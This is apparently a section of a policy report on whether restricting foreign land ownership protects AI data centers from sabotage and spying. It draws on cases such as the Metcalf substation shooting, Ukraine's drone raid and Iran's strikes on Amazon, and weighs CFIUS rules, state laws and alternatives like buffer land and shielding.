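The best-known cost estimate for such an attack comes from Harris and Harris, the Gladstone AI consultants, who wrote in April 2025 that $20,000 to $30,000 could be enough to put a $2 billion data center out of action for more than six months. Their evidence comes largely from a November 2024 visit to a working data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

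The estimate combines two people's opinions. A special forces operator with firsthand experience of similar operations thought the attack would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the parts. The data center's security lead guessed how long repairs would take: "A year? Six months at least." The $30,000 figure appears in a footnote about what may be a different attack.

These people were well placed to judge, but nobody tested the attack, and the published report redacts how it would work. Readers therefore can't check the price or tell how close the attacker would have to be. The price also probably leaves out salaries, scouting and the cost of getting people in and out of the country.

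The attack would be cheap for the damage it did, even if its true cost were a hundred times the $30,000 estimate. If a $2 billion site has a useful life of five years, six idle months waste about $200 million. That is more than 6,000 times $30,000 and about 67 times $3 million.

Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Like shielding, these additions would work no matter who the neighbors are. But the team also found other serious weaknesses, and Harris and Harris don't say that all of them are cheap to fix.

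### How close attackers have been

Attackers have sometimes needed only minutes near a target. In April 2013, someone shot at an electrical substation in Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). The shots came from about 60 yards away, outside the fence, according to Utility Dive. Power Magazine reports that the police arrived about a minute after the attackers apparently left and that repairs took nearly a month. Five years later, the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* still described the attacker as unknown.

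No customers lost power after the Metcalf shooting, because grid operators rerouted electricity. In 2016 a rifle attack on a smaller substation in Utah reportedly left 13,000 customers without power for up to eight hours. The effect of an attack may therefore depend more on spare capacity than on the amount of damage. A company with all its best chips on one campus has less spare capacity than the California grid did.

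The United States responded to Metcalf by making utilities protect their most important substations. Since 2015, a standard has required them to identify these sites, assess the threats and write security plans that an outside party reviews. Data centers have no comparable federal standard, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, which David Feith cites as a warning about foreign-owned land, took much longer to prepare. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that planning began more than 18 months before the attack. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so all 117 together cost less than $120,000. That total excludes the much larger effort of getting them into position.

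Ukraine did use property in Russia. Its agents set up a front company in Chelyabinsk, where they rented offices and warehouses near the local office of Russia's security service, the FSB. They also bought five trucks and hired drivers, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*. Forces News reports that the drivers didn't know about the plan.

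But Chelyabinsk is about 800 miles from the nearest of the four air bases. On the day of the attack, the trucks were a few miles from their targets, in places such as roadsides and fuel stations. The agents had already left Russia, and the pilots flew the drones from outside the country. Ukraine needed a base inside Russia, but not beside the airfields.

Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its air war against Iran partly with drones launched from inside Iran. Israeli officials told reporters that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled in weapons well beforehand and set up a drone base near Tehran. They said the weapons hit missile launchers and air defenses. It isn't publicly clear who owned or rented the base. Israel also had an interest in making Iran feel that Israeli agents were everywhere.

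Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 needed no such preparation on the ground. Fortune (2026) reports that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit Amazon's sites in the region multiple times during the war, with missiles and drones.

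Amazon waived its customers' March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and said at the end of April that repairs would take several more months (Slashdot, *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*). In September, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

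This makes Gladstone AI's estimate of six months or more easier to believe, but it is little evidence for the $30,000 price, because repeated military strikes are very different from a single attack on that budget. Most of Amazon's customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI company could restore its weights the same way, but it might struggle to find enough spare chips to continue training.

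| Attack | Distance from the target | Time near the target | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | About 60 yards | 19 minutes of shooting | None known | Nearly a month of repairs, no blackout |
| Ukraine on Russian air bases, 2025 | A few miles | The day of the attack, after about 18 months of preparation | Rented, about 800 miles from the nearest base | 41 aircraft hit according to Ukraine, about 20 according to US officials |
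| Israel in Iran, 2025 | Inside the country, partly near Tehran | Unclear, but prepared well beforehand | A drone base, with no public record of its owner | Missile launchers and air defenses hit |
| Iran on Amazon sites, 2026 | Launched from outside the host countries | None needed | None needed | Some services offline for more than six months |

The Ukrainian and Israeli operations are the best evidence that a saboteur can gain from having people or equipment in the target's country. Metcalf supports the narrower claim that some attackers have to come very close but don't need to stay. The strikes on Amazon show that a state with weapons in range doesn't need anyone nearby. Israel's base near Tehran is the closest match for what Feith fears, but there is no public evidence in any of the four cases that the attackers owned land next to the target.

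Nearby property could still have made Ukraine's operation easier. A truck can break down, the police can stop it, and a driver can become suspicious of the cargo. Launching from a warehouse a few miles from the target would avoid most of the journey and let the attackers act at shorter notice. This matters most to a state that wants to stay ready for years without knowing when, or whether, it will attack.

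### Why American sites are different

Iran could attack Amazon's data centers from its own territory because they were just across the Persian Gulf. New Carlisle, Indiana, is about 6,600 miles from Beijing. If China fired a missile at it, American commanders would have minutes to decide whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. If the Chinese government wanted to damage one data center, it would have strong reasons to hack it or attack it from inside the United States instead.

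Ukraine's operation is therefore more relevant to an American compute site than Iran's strikes are. Belaya, the most distant base Ukraine hit, is more than 2,500 miles from Ukraine, and Russia had treated that distance as protection. Ukraine's operation also shows how large an area a company would have to watch. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, and a company can't keep strangers off every public road in it.

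It is also harder to defend the building against sabotage than against eavesdropping, which good shielding can largely stop. Brookings warns that physical defenses against drones are costly and may not reliably stop repeated attacks by large numbers of cheap ones. Neighbors therefore deserve more attention as possible saboteurs than as eavesdroppers, at least until the defenses improve.

### Whether a crypto mine could disrupt the grid

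Feith's other worry about crypto mines is that "they can sabotage the power grid because they draw so much power," as he told CBS News. This wouldn't require the mine to collect anything or damage the compute site directly. (President Biden's order against the Cheyenne mine cited possible surveillance, not danger to the grid.)

A grid has to keep supply and demand almost equal at every moment. If a very large customer suddenly stops using power, or starts using much more, other parts of the system must adjust within seconds. The American Security Project says that coordinated hackers could cause swings of more than 100 megawatts at a single data center, and that these could spread into wider failures.

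A swing of 100 megawatts is serious for a small local network but modest for a regional grid. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, and grid operators plan for one to shut down without warning. A single mine would have to be extremely large to cause a disturbance of that size. Coordinated swings at several mines would be more dangerous, especially if the grid were already short of power.

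The best evidence that large loads can cause trouble comes from accidents. In July 2024, after a grid fault in Northern Virginia, about 60 data centers switched to backup power at nearly the same time. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, fifteen times the swing that the American Security Project describes. Operators had to adjust the system, but there was no blackout.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found in September 2025 that the models and procedures for connecting large data centers were inadequate, according to the American Security Project. Data centers later disconnected unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, which led to changes in how operators model, monitor and connect them. These events show that the physical concern is real, but not that anyone has used a mine as a weapon.

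It also shows that AI data centers can pose the same danger on a larger scale. New Carlisle can draw more than ten times that 100-megawatt swing. If hackers could switch a compute site's load on and off, they might do more harm to the grid than they could through most mines.

A mine's distance from a compute site is a poor guide to the risk it poses. A mine 30 miles away that shares the site's main power connection could easily cause more trouble than one across the road that gets its power through a separate part of the network. Some disturbances hardly depend on location, because changes in the grid's frequency spread across many states. To find the risky mines, an official would need a map of the grid as well as a map of who owns the land.

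Ownership is also an incomplete guide to the risk, because someone other than the mine's owner could control the machines. That could be Bitmain's staff in China, if they really have remote access, or a hacker with no connection to the owner.

Bitcoin miners already change their power use quickly for ordinary reasons. Riot Platforms, an American company that mines in Texas, reported earning $31.7 million in credits in August 2023, mostly for cutting its use when electricity was scarce. Grid operators value this flexibility, so they have a reason to preserve it while limiting how suddenly a large customer can change its load. Such a limit would apply to every owner and also reduce the danger from accidents.

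A grid disturbance would probably also do less lasting harm than a direct attack. Data centers have backup power, and blackouts usually end within hours or days, although a badly timed interruption could damage equipment or ruin work. Brookings notes that American developers are quickly building dedicated power plants beside data centers. A mine on any grid connection would pose little threat to a site that can run on its own plant without the grid.

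### Why a state might prepare and then wait

A government that can damage a compute site may still choose not to. States routinely spy on one another, and the usual penalties are arrests, expulsions and sanctions. Destroying part of a multibillion-dollar American data center could start a war. Ukraine and Iran were each already at war when they carried out the attacks in the table, and Israel carried out its attack as it was starting one. The Metcalf attacker's motive is unknown.

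Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the attack on Amazon and said they had targeted the company for supporting the US military. Deterrence had largely failed by then, because the United States was already bombing Iran. China would have much more to lose from an attack in peacetime.

However, deterrence doesn't stop a state from preparing for sabotage. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American communications, energy, transportation and water networks for at least five years. It concluded that they wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict, such as one over Taiwan. The American Security Project says the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations. One was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had access to the network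 for ten months.

The hackers worked remotely, so although this is strong evidence that China prepares for sabotage, it is weak evidence that China needs land nearby to do so. Compute sites depend on the same kinds of utilities, so China might be able to interrupt a site's operations without having anyone near it. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed that their cyberattack had destroyed a data center used by Russia's military, energy and telecommunications operators.

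Keeping weapons or equipment in a warehouse for years is riskier. If American investigators had a 2 percent chance of finding them each month, the weapons or equipment would have about a 70 percent chance of staying hidden for 18 months but only a 30 percent chance of staying hidden for five years. The discovery of a stock of armed drones in Indiana could also cause the crisis that China was trying to avoid, whereas the discovery of hackers in a utility's network is embarrassing for China.

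China might accept that risk if it expected a war soon or feared that the United States would shut out its hackers when fighting began. Property could be useful then, though China could also keep the warehouse empty and bring in the equipment later. An empty warehouse is legal and hard to tell from a bad investment, so its owner could wait much longer than if the equipment were already inside.

Harris and Harris worry about a different exception to deterrence. If an American company seemed close to building AI much more capable than humans, they think China might copy what it needed and then secretly sabotage the company's work. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal in such a race. They want defenses good enough to make an attacker leave evidence, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. Getting enough evidence to identify an attacker can be hard. At Metcalf,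 someone shot at a substation for 19 minutes, and investigators still hadn't identified the attacker five years later.

Attackers who want to avoid blame also have reason to prefer hacking. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, of competition between two countries. According to the article, an adversary would probably begin mostly with cyber methods, which leave less evidence of who was responsible. This is a judgment about incentives, since the model has no numerical simulation behind it.

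A state can cause physical damage without a military operation by hiring someone local. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer, a British man, Dylan Earl, had arranged the attack online with people connected to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. The men didn't need a front company or land next to the warehouse.

The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign states to physically attack data centers in the United States. It says protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against data centers. A foreign intelligence service could conceal its role by paying or encouraging such people, and investigators might never find the connection.

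But hired attackers are less reliable than trained ones. British police caught Earl and several of the others, and the evidence included their messages. Gladstone AI's estimate came from people with military experience, so an amateur with $30,000 might do much less damage. A state that needed to disable several sites on the same day would probably want its own people to plan the attack, even if it hired the drivers, as Ukraine did.

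## Whether land restrictions block the access that matters

Ukraine's agents rented their warehouses, Russia's officers parked a car in The Hague, and the men who burned the London warehouse had no property next to it. A law that only banned buying land would not have stopped any of them. A land restriction protects a compute site only if it denies spies something they can't easily get another way.

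### What a spy gains by owning the land

An owner can stay indefinitely, keep other people out, install a large power supply and build. CFIUS uses a similar list of rights to decide which deals it can review. According to Soza, a lawyer at Jackson Walker, it can review a deal only if the foreign buyer gets at least three of the listed rights, which include entering the property and keeping others out. CFIUS also covers leases, because a tenant can have most of these rights.

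The cheaper ways of getting close each have a drawback. A parked car soon attracts attention. A small drone can fly over the fence, but its battery usually lasts less than an hour. A hired local may go to the police. A hacked computer across the street, like the one Russian hackers used in Washington, costs no rent and can stay in place for months, but the hacker is limited to the antenna it already has.

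A rented room solves most of these problems. The spy can lock the door, stay for years and plug a receiver into an ordinary outlet. That is enough to pick up a covert signal from planted software, watch deliveries or meet people who work at the site.

Ownership helps more with operations that need a lot of space or construction. The 11-meter dish that might make up for 100 meters of distance would have to go inside a building with suitable walls, and a landlord would probably notice a tenant replacing them. Owning the building would also help a saboteur who wanted to store drones for five years. Disturbing the power grid takes many megawatts, though a tenant in an industrial building might also be able to get that much power.

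A deed puts the buyer's name in public records, while many leases stay private, so a law that pushes spies from buying to renting may make them harder to find.

### Which sites CFIUS protects

CFIUS can review land deals at certain ports and near US government sites. In November 2024, the Treasury Department added 59 military sites to its list of covered sites and removed three that had become redundant (Federal Register, 2024). The new total is 227, according to Federal Times' *US to expand control of land sales to foreigners near military sites*. The sites include air bases, ammunition plants, training ranges, research laboratories and remote radar stations in Alaska. CFIUS can review deals within one mile of some sites and within 100 miles of others.

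Private AI data centers aren't on CFIUS's list, and CFIUS can't simply add them, however valuable their models are. The legal definition of a qualifying site, which FindLaw reproduces, covers ports, military installations and other government facilities or property. A supercomputing site on Maui qualifies because it belongs to the Air Force.

This could change for some sites. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns, Government Oversight Is Redefining Data Center Development* reports that a May 2025 executive order told officials to designate AI data centers at Energy Department facilities as "critical defense facilities". Since those are on federal property, CFIUS might be able to list them. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would require the cybersecurity agency CISA to identify data centers that count as critical infrastructure and plan their defense, but such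 planning is different from reviewing purchases of neighboring land.

For now, a private compute site gets this protection only if it happens to be near a listed base, as Microsoft's data center in Cheyenne was. Anthropic's campus in New Carlisle is about 190 miles from Muscatatuck, the Indiana training center that the Treasury added to the list in 2024, so it falls outside that center's 100-mile zone.

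CFIUS has much more power over who invests in the data center itself. According to ArentFox Schiff, CFIUS can review investments in data center businesses that develop critical technology or hold Americans' sensitive personal data. Filing is voluntary for deals involving nearby land, but some investors in these businesses must file before closing a deal. The penalty for not doing so can be $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

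### Distances and exceptions

The one-mile zone would be wide enough to stop most of the eavesdropping that researchers have demonstrated. The longest range in published tests of covert radio signals was 137 meters, about a twelfth of a mile. The Kraken experiment on a chip's ordinary emanations barely worked at 1 meter. Intelligence agencies may be able to eavesdrop from farther away than academics, but a mile leaves some margin for that.

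A 100-mile zone is much harder to justify for a compute site. Its radius is nearly 1,200 times the longest of those ranges, and the National Law Review calculates that it covers more than 31,000 square miles. The article estimates that the 2024 additions could put another 600,000 square miles under review, about a sixth of the area of the United States. A zone that large makes more sense around a bombing range, where aircraft fly far beyond the fence and send radio signals that people can receive from a long way off.

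A mile is too short, however, to stop drones like the ones Ukraine launched from trucks a few miles away.

The Treasury hasn't published a calculation that links either distance to what a spy could collect. When someone asked it to extend the one-mile zone to 30 miles, it replied that the Pentagon had chosen the sites and their coverage after considering each site's operations, assets, missions and training. It also refused to bar all foreign buyers near bases, because it can act only on the risks of a particular deal.

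The exceptions are a bigger problem than the distances. The U.S. Treasury's *Are all real estate transactions covered* lists deals that CFIUS can't review under its real estate rules, including the purchase or lease of a single home, some commercial space in buildings with several tenants, and most property in urban areas unless it is close to a listed site or part of a port. These exceptions spare many ordinary buyers a federal investigation, but they can also cover the city apartment or small office that a spy who wanted to overhear researchers would probably choose.

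### What the farmland figures show

The public debate focuses on farmland, and Chinese investors own little of it. In October 2026, American Farm Bureau Federation economists analyzed the latest federal data, which run through the end of 2024. According to *AFBF* in The Farmer's Exchange, Chinese investors held about 245,000 acres, or 0.02 percent of privately held agricultural land. That was 11 percent less than a year earlier and about 136,000 acres below the 2021 peak. All foreign investors together held about 47.2 million acres, and Canadian investors held a third of that.

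Some of the fall since 2021 may not be real. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Agriculture Department had counted the largest China-linked holding twice in data through 2021. The figures also rely on owners to report their own holdings. Voidly, which compiles the federal records, points out that they show the nationality of the first investor reported, who may not be the ultimate owner. Another 2.9 million acres, about twelve times the Chinese total, have no usable country listed.

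These numbers don't measure how much land Chinese investors hold near compute sites. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Annual Report on Virginia Agricultural Land in Foreign Ownership* (2026) counts 4,654 Chinese-held acres in a state with an enormous number of data centers, but we can't tell from a statewide total how many of those acres are beside one. The Cheyenne mine took up 12 acres, about one twenty-thousandth of the national total. Many of the properties best suited to spying, such as warehouses and offices, aren't farmland and may never appear in this data.

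Federal law doesn't stop anyone from buying farmland because of nationality. The main federal law, from 1978, only requires foreign investors to disclose their holdings, as Brown of the National Agricultural Law Center explains. The Agriculture Department can fine them up to 25 percent of the land's value if they don't. *Update on Reporting Requirements for Foreign Agricultural Landholders* (Krawiec and Kelly, 2026) reports that the department imposed $245,357 in penalties in 2025, down from more than $1.2 million in 2024. The Trump administration was promising stricter enforcement at the time.

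The penalties also can't be used to count spies. *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period*, a December 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says that wind and solar developers make up a large share of recent late filers. Some data center companies filed late too.

Officials have rarely forced a sale. President Biden's order in Cheyenne is the only well-known order to sell land beside a data center. In October 2023, Arkansas ordered a subsidiary of Syngenta, a Chinese-owned seed company, to sell 160 acres of farmland. An ordinary local vote, rather than a forced sale, stopped Fufeng's corn mill near Grand Forks. According to WGLT (2025), the city council refused permission to build the mill after the Air Force objected, and the company put the land up for sale. The council could have stopped an American company's project in the same way.

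### The golf courses beside Barksdale

Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana is the headquarters of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A Chinese-born US citizen owns two golf courses within two miles of the command, one bordering the base to the north and the other to the south. *Espionage on the Golf Course*, from the Special Operations Association of America, describes the case, relying on a January 2026 story in the Daily Caller.

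The ownership, the location and the owner's citizenship are simple facts. The Daily Caller also reported that the owner used to belong to the Chinese Communist Party, met Chinese government organizations several times, and agreed to help recruit talent for a Chinese development zone that works on AI and supercomputers. It reported that China paid him while he led a Chinese delegation through Louisiana, and that he wrote in a memoir of wanting to serve "China's core interests". If these reports are accurate, they show close ties to Chinese officials.

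The owner's contacts and the location of the land don't show spying. Edward Croot, a retired Army colonel, told SOAA that the owner probably bought the land to collect information on the command, but this is an inference from those facts. SOAA doesn't report any charges or surveillance equipment on either course. Many American states were trying to attract Chinese investment in those years, and someone with contacts in both countries could make money by helping them. Customers called one course "abandoned" and the other "a dump", which might mean that golf isn't the owner's priority, or only that the business is doing badly.

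Whatever the truth is, a land restriction based on nationality wouldn't have prevented the purchase. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who studies foreign investment at Indiana University, told SOAA that CFIUS can't review purchases by American citizens. Florida's SB 264 and Texas's SB 17 also exempt citizens. Croot wants CFIUS to cover all land within 10 miles of government sites, but that wouldn't let it review a citizen's purchase.

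The restrictions can also miss land bought before a site was listed. Barksdale was added to the 100-mile list only on December 9, 2024, and the change doesn't apply to earlier purchases. Even a Chinese state-owned company that bought a golf course nearby in 2023 could have avoided the new rule.

CFIUS has some power over purchases made through fronts. In the Federal Register (2023), the Treasury notes that a covered deal can be any arrangement that the parties designed to evade review. If a foreign company secretly paid for a citizen's purchase, officials might have a case, but they would first have to discover the payment, which is ordinary counterintelligence work that the FBI can do without a land law.

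Legislators could close the gap by extending the land restrictions to naturalized citizens, but this would be a bad way to find spies. It would treat millions of Americans as suspects because of where they were born, and courts would almost certainly strike it down. It would also miss an American-born buyer who needed money and agreed to work for Beijing.

### Florida's rule for large facilities

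Governor Ron DeSantis signed Florida's newest law in this area, SB 484, on May 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 1. It bars public electric utilities from knowingly serving large facilities that a "foreign entity of concern" owns or controls, according to ArentFox Schiff. These entities include companies that the government of a listed country owns or controls, and companies with their legal home or main place of business there. The law presumes that anyone with at least 25 percent of the votes or profits has control.

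SB 484 sets the threshold for a large data center at 50 megawatts, about the average power use of 40,000 American homes. A Chinese engineer who buys a house in Orlando would fall far below it. Utilities have few customers this big and study their plans closely before connecting them, so checking who controls these customers should add little work.

The law addresses some dangers much better than others. It could stop a Chinese-controlled company from running a very large crypto mine that might disturb the grid, or a large data center where American companies rent space. It wouldn't stop a listening post, which needs less power than a restaurant. It may also not cover a Chinese tenant in an American-owned data center, since the tenant doesn't control the facility. And a company that builds its own power plant may not need the utility.

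A Chinese investor could avoid the 25 percent presumption of control by taking 24 percent and relying on a friendly partner for the rest. The state could still try to prove control, but a utility's staff may struggle to trace ownership through shell companies in the British Virgin Islands.

Arkansas has gone further with a law that bars certain foreign owners from crypto mining and from controlling data centers. Both states regulate what a company operates instead of where a person lives. This avoids most of the harm that critics of SB 264 describe, though a private Chinese company with no intelligence ties still loses business because of its home country.

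### What the alternatives would block

Compute sites have several other ways to protect themselves from neighbors, and most of these don't depend on the neighbor's nationality.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning categories of foreign buyers | Openly foreign companies and some fronts | Citizens, brief visits, hacked neighbors | Home buyers, sellers and agents |
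| Reviewing individual purchases | Suspicious buyers of useful properties | Unreported deals and convincing fronts | Some buyers, who wait months, and officials |
| Buffer land that the site owns | Close listening by anyone | Drones, insiders, distant cable taps | The company and reluctant sellers |
| Shielding | Leaked and covert radio signals | Sabotage, cameras, insiders | The company, mainly before construction |
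| Vetting tenants and contractors | Some hostile people and equipment inside | Neighbors and well-prepared recruits | The company and the people it checks |
| Disclosing owners | Little directly, but it gives investigators leads | Owners who lie | Everyone who has to file |

Buying buffer land can cost little compared with building the campus. For a campus of one square mile, a 150-meter buffer would cover about 256 acres. At $20,000 an acre (an invented price), it would cost about $5 million, or roughly 0.01 percent of what the New Carlisle campus has cost so far. A one-mile buffer would cover about 4,600 acres and cost $91 million, or 0.2 percent. A five-mile buffer would cost about $1.3 billion and require buying out whole towns.

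A company could therefore guard against eavesdropping from most demonstrated ranges at its own expense, without any new law. Some neighbors will refuse to sell or ask for ten times the usual price, and the company can't buy a public highway. But it can often put its most sensitive buildings far from the road.

Shielding blocks radio signals better than buffer land does, but buffer land also keeps cameras and microphones away, so a company planning a new site could sensibly use both.

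Reviewing purchases makes the most sense for properties that would be useful to a spy. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one in 50 foreign-controlled companies buying an industrial building beside a compute site works for an intelligence service, compared with one in 100,000 foreign home buyers in the state. Officials would have to investigate about 50 companies to find one that does, or about 100,000 home buyers. A ban on both groups would turn away 49 innocent companies for each one that works for an intelligence service, and 99,999 innocent home buyers for each one that does.

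Reviews could also cover very little land. Fifty campuses of one square mile each, with one-mile zones around them, would take up about 400 square miles, or 1.3 percent of a single 100-mile zone. Congress would first have to expand CFIUS's authority to private sites. It would also need to make filing mandatory, or CFIUS would again depend on tips from companies like Microsoft.

Some European governments review who controls data centers. Freshfields' *Digital infrastructure* (2026) describes a Dutch rule that requires buyers to notify the government when they acquire at least 30 percent of the votes in a data center of 50 megawatts or more. The rule applies to Dutch buyers too, which answers the charge that it discriminates against foreign buyers. No publicly known Dutch decision has blocked a data center deal, so it is hard to tell how much the rule achieves.

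Vetting matters most in shared buildings. Perkins Coie's *National Security & Cross-Border Risk Data Center Checklist* advises companies to assess a site's location risks separately from its ownership risks, and to check investors, vendors and customers. The federal government could require more vetting, but it hasn't. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had planned supply-chain rules specifically for data centers and hasn't issued a draft. The lack of these rules seems more urgent than farm ownership, because a technician who replaces servers has far better access than any neighbor.

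In June 2026 the Agriculture Department proposed changes to foreign investors' farmland reports that would make them more useful to CFIUS (Federal Register, 2026). Investors would have to name the people who ultimately control the land. According to Wiley's alert, they would also have to submit a digital map, and investors from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would have to report leases of any length. The department reopened comments on the proposal until December 11.

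The proposed fines would rise faster for those investors. *New USDA Proposed Rule to Hit Foreign Ownership and Broaden Reporting Requirements*, an earlier Wiley alert, puts the increase at 2.5 percent of the land's value a week, compared with 1.5 percent for other foreigners. The fines would reach the 25 percent maximum in about ten weeks instead of seventeen. On land worth $1 million the maximum is $250,000, which wouldn't deter an intelligence service with $10 million to spend. However, a false report could give the FBI a reason to look more closely at an owner it would otherwise ignore.

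### How the signaling claim holds up

If land restrictions are mostly a show of resolve, we would expect them to focus on visible purchases, leave gaps that a spy could use, and get little enforcement. The federal farmland law fits this description fairly well. It covers farms but not warehouses, and it currently exempts leases shorter than ten years, which is long enough to run a listening post. But the law dates from 1978, long before the rivalry with China, and the Agriculture Department is now trying to close the lease gap. Officials who cared only about appearances would have little reason to pursue a technical change that few voters will hear about.

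The enforcement record is stronger evidence for the signaling claim. Penalties fell by about 80 percent in the same year that officials announced a plan to protect farmland from foreign adversaries. One year isn't much evidence, since a few large cases can change the total and the department was reorganizing the program. If penalties stay low after the new rules take effect, innocent explanations will be less plausible.

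CFIUS fits the signaling claim less well. It covers leases as well as purchases, reviews deals one by one, and in Cheyenne made the owners remove their equipment. Its zones extend a round number of miles from each base, as expected under the signaling claim, but the Pentagon helped set those distances, so their roundness may only reflect that nobody knows exactly how far away is safe.

President Trump's defense of Chinese land purchases is a problem for both sides. In May 2026, during his trip to Beijing, an interviewer asked him about Chinese purchases of farmland and of land near military bases. Farm Policy News' *Trump Defends Chinese Purchases of U.S. Farmland* reports that he defended them, arguing that restrictions would lower land prices and hurt farmers. His administration's 2025 plan had aimed to stop such purchases, and a policy that the president abandons during a summit isn't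 a convincing signal of resolve. But his reason also suggests that restrictions carry more political risk than Qian thinks, because they could anger voters who want to sell their farmland.

Congress's behavior fit the signaling claim better. Just before the trip, members of both parties introduced a bill to restrict foreign adversaries' purchases of farmland and of real estate near military bases. ArentFox Schiff counts at least 28 states with some restriction on foreign ownership of property or critical infrastructure. Chinese investors hold little land, so it is unlikely that all 28 states have a serious problem with Chinese spies buying it.

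SB 484 seems to have a more practical purpose, since it covers a small number of powerful facilities and has utilities check them. But if Florida has no large facilities under Chinese control, the law costs the state almost nothing and may never be enforced, so a politician who only wanted to look tough could support it too. The test of its purpose is whether a utility ever refuses a customer because of it.

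The signaling claim explains less about why land restrictions leave out private AI data centers. A politician could easily have added these sites to the list of places that foreigners can't live near, whether to look tough about AI espionage or out of sincere fear of it. CFIUS's rules and Florida's 2023 list omit them, probably because officials wrote both with military bases, ports and power plants in mind.
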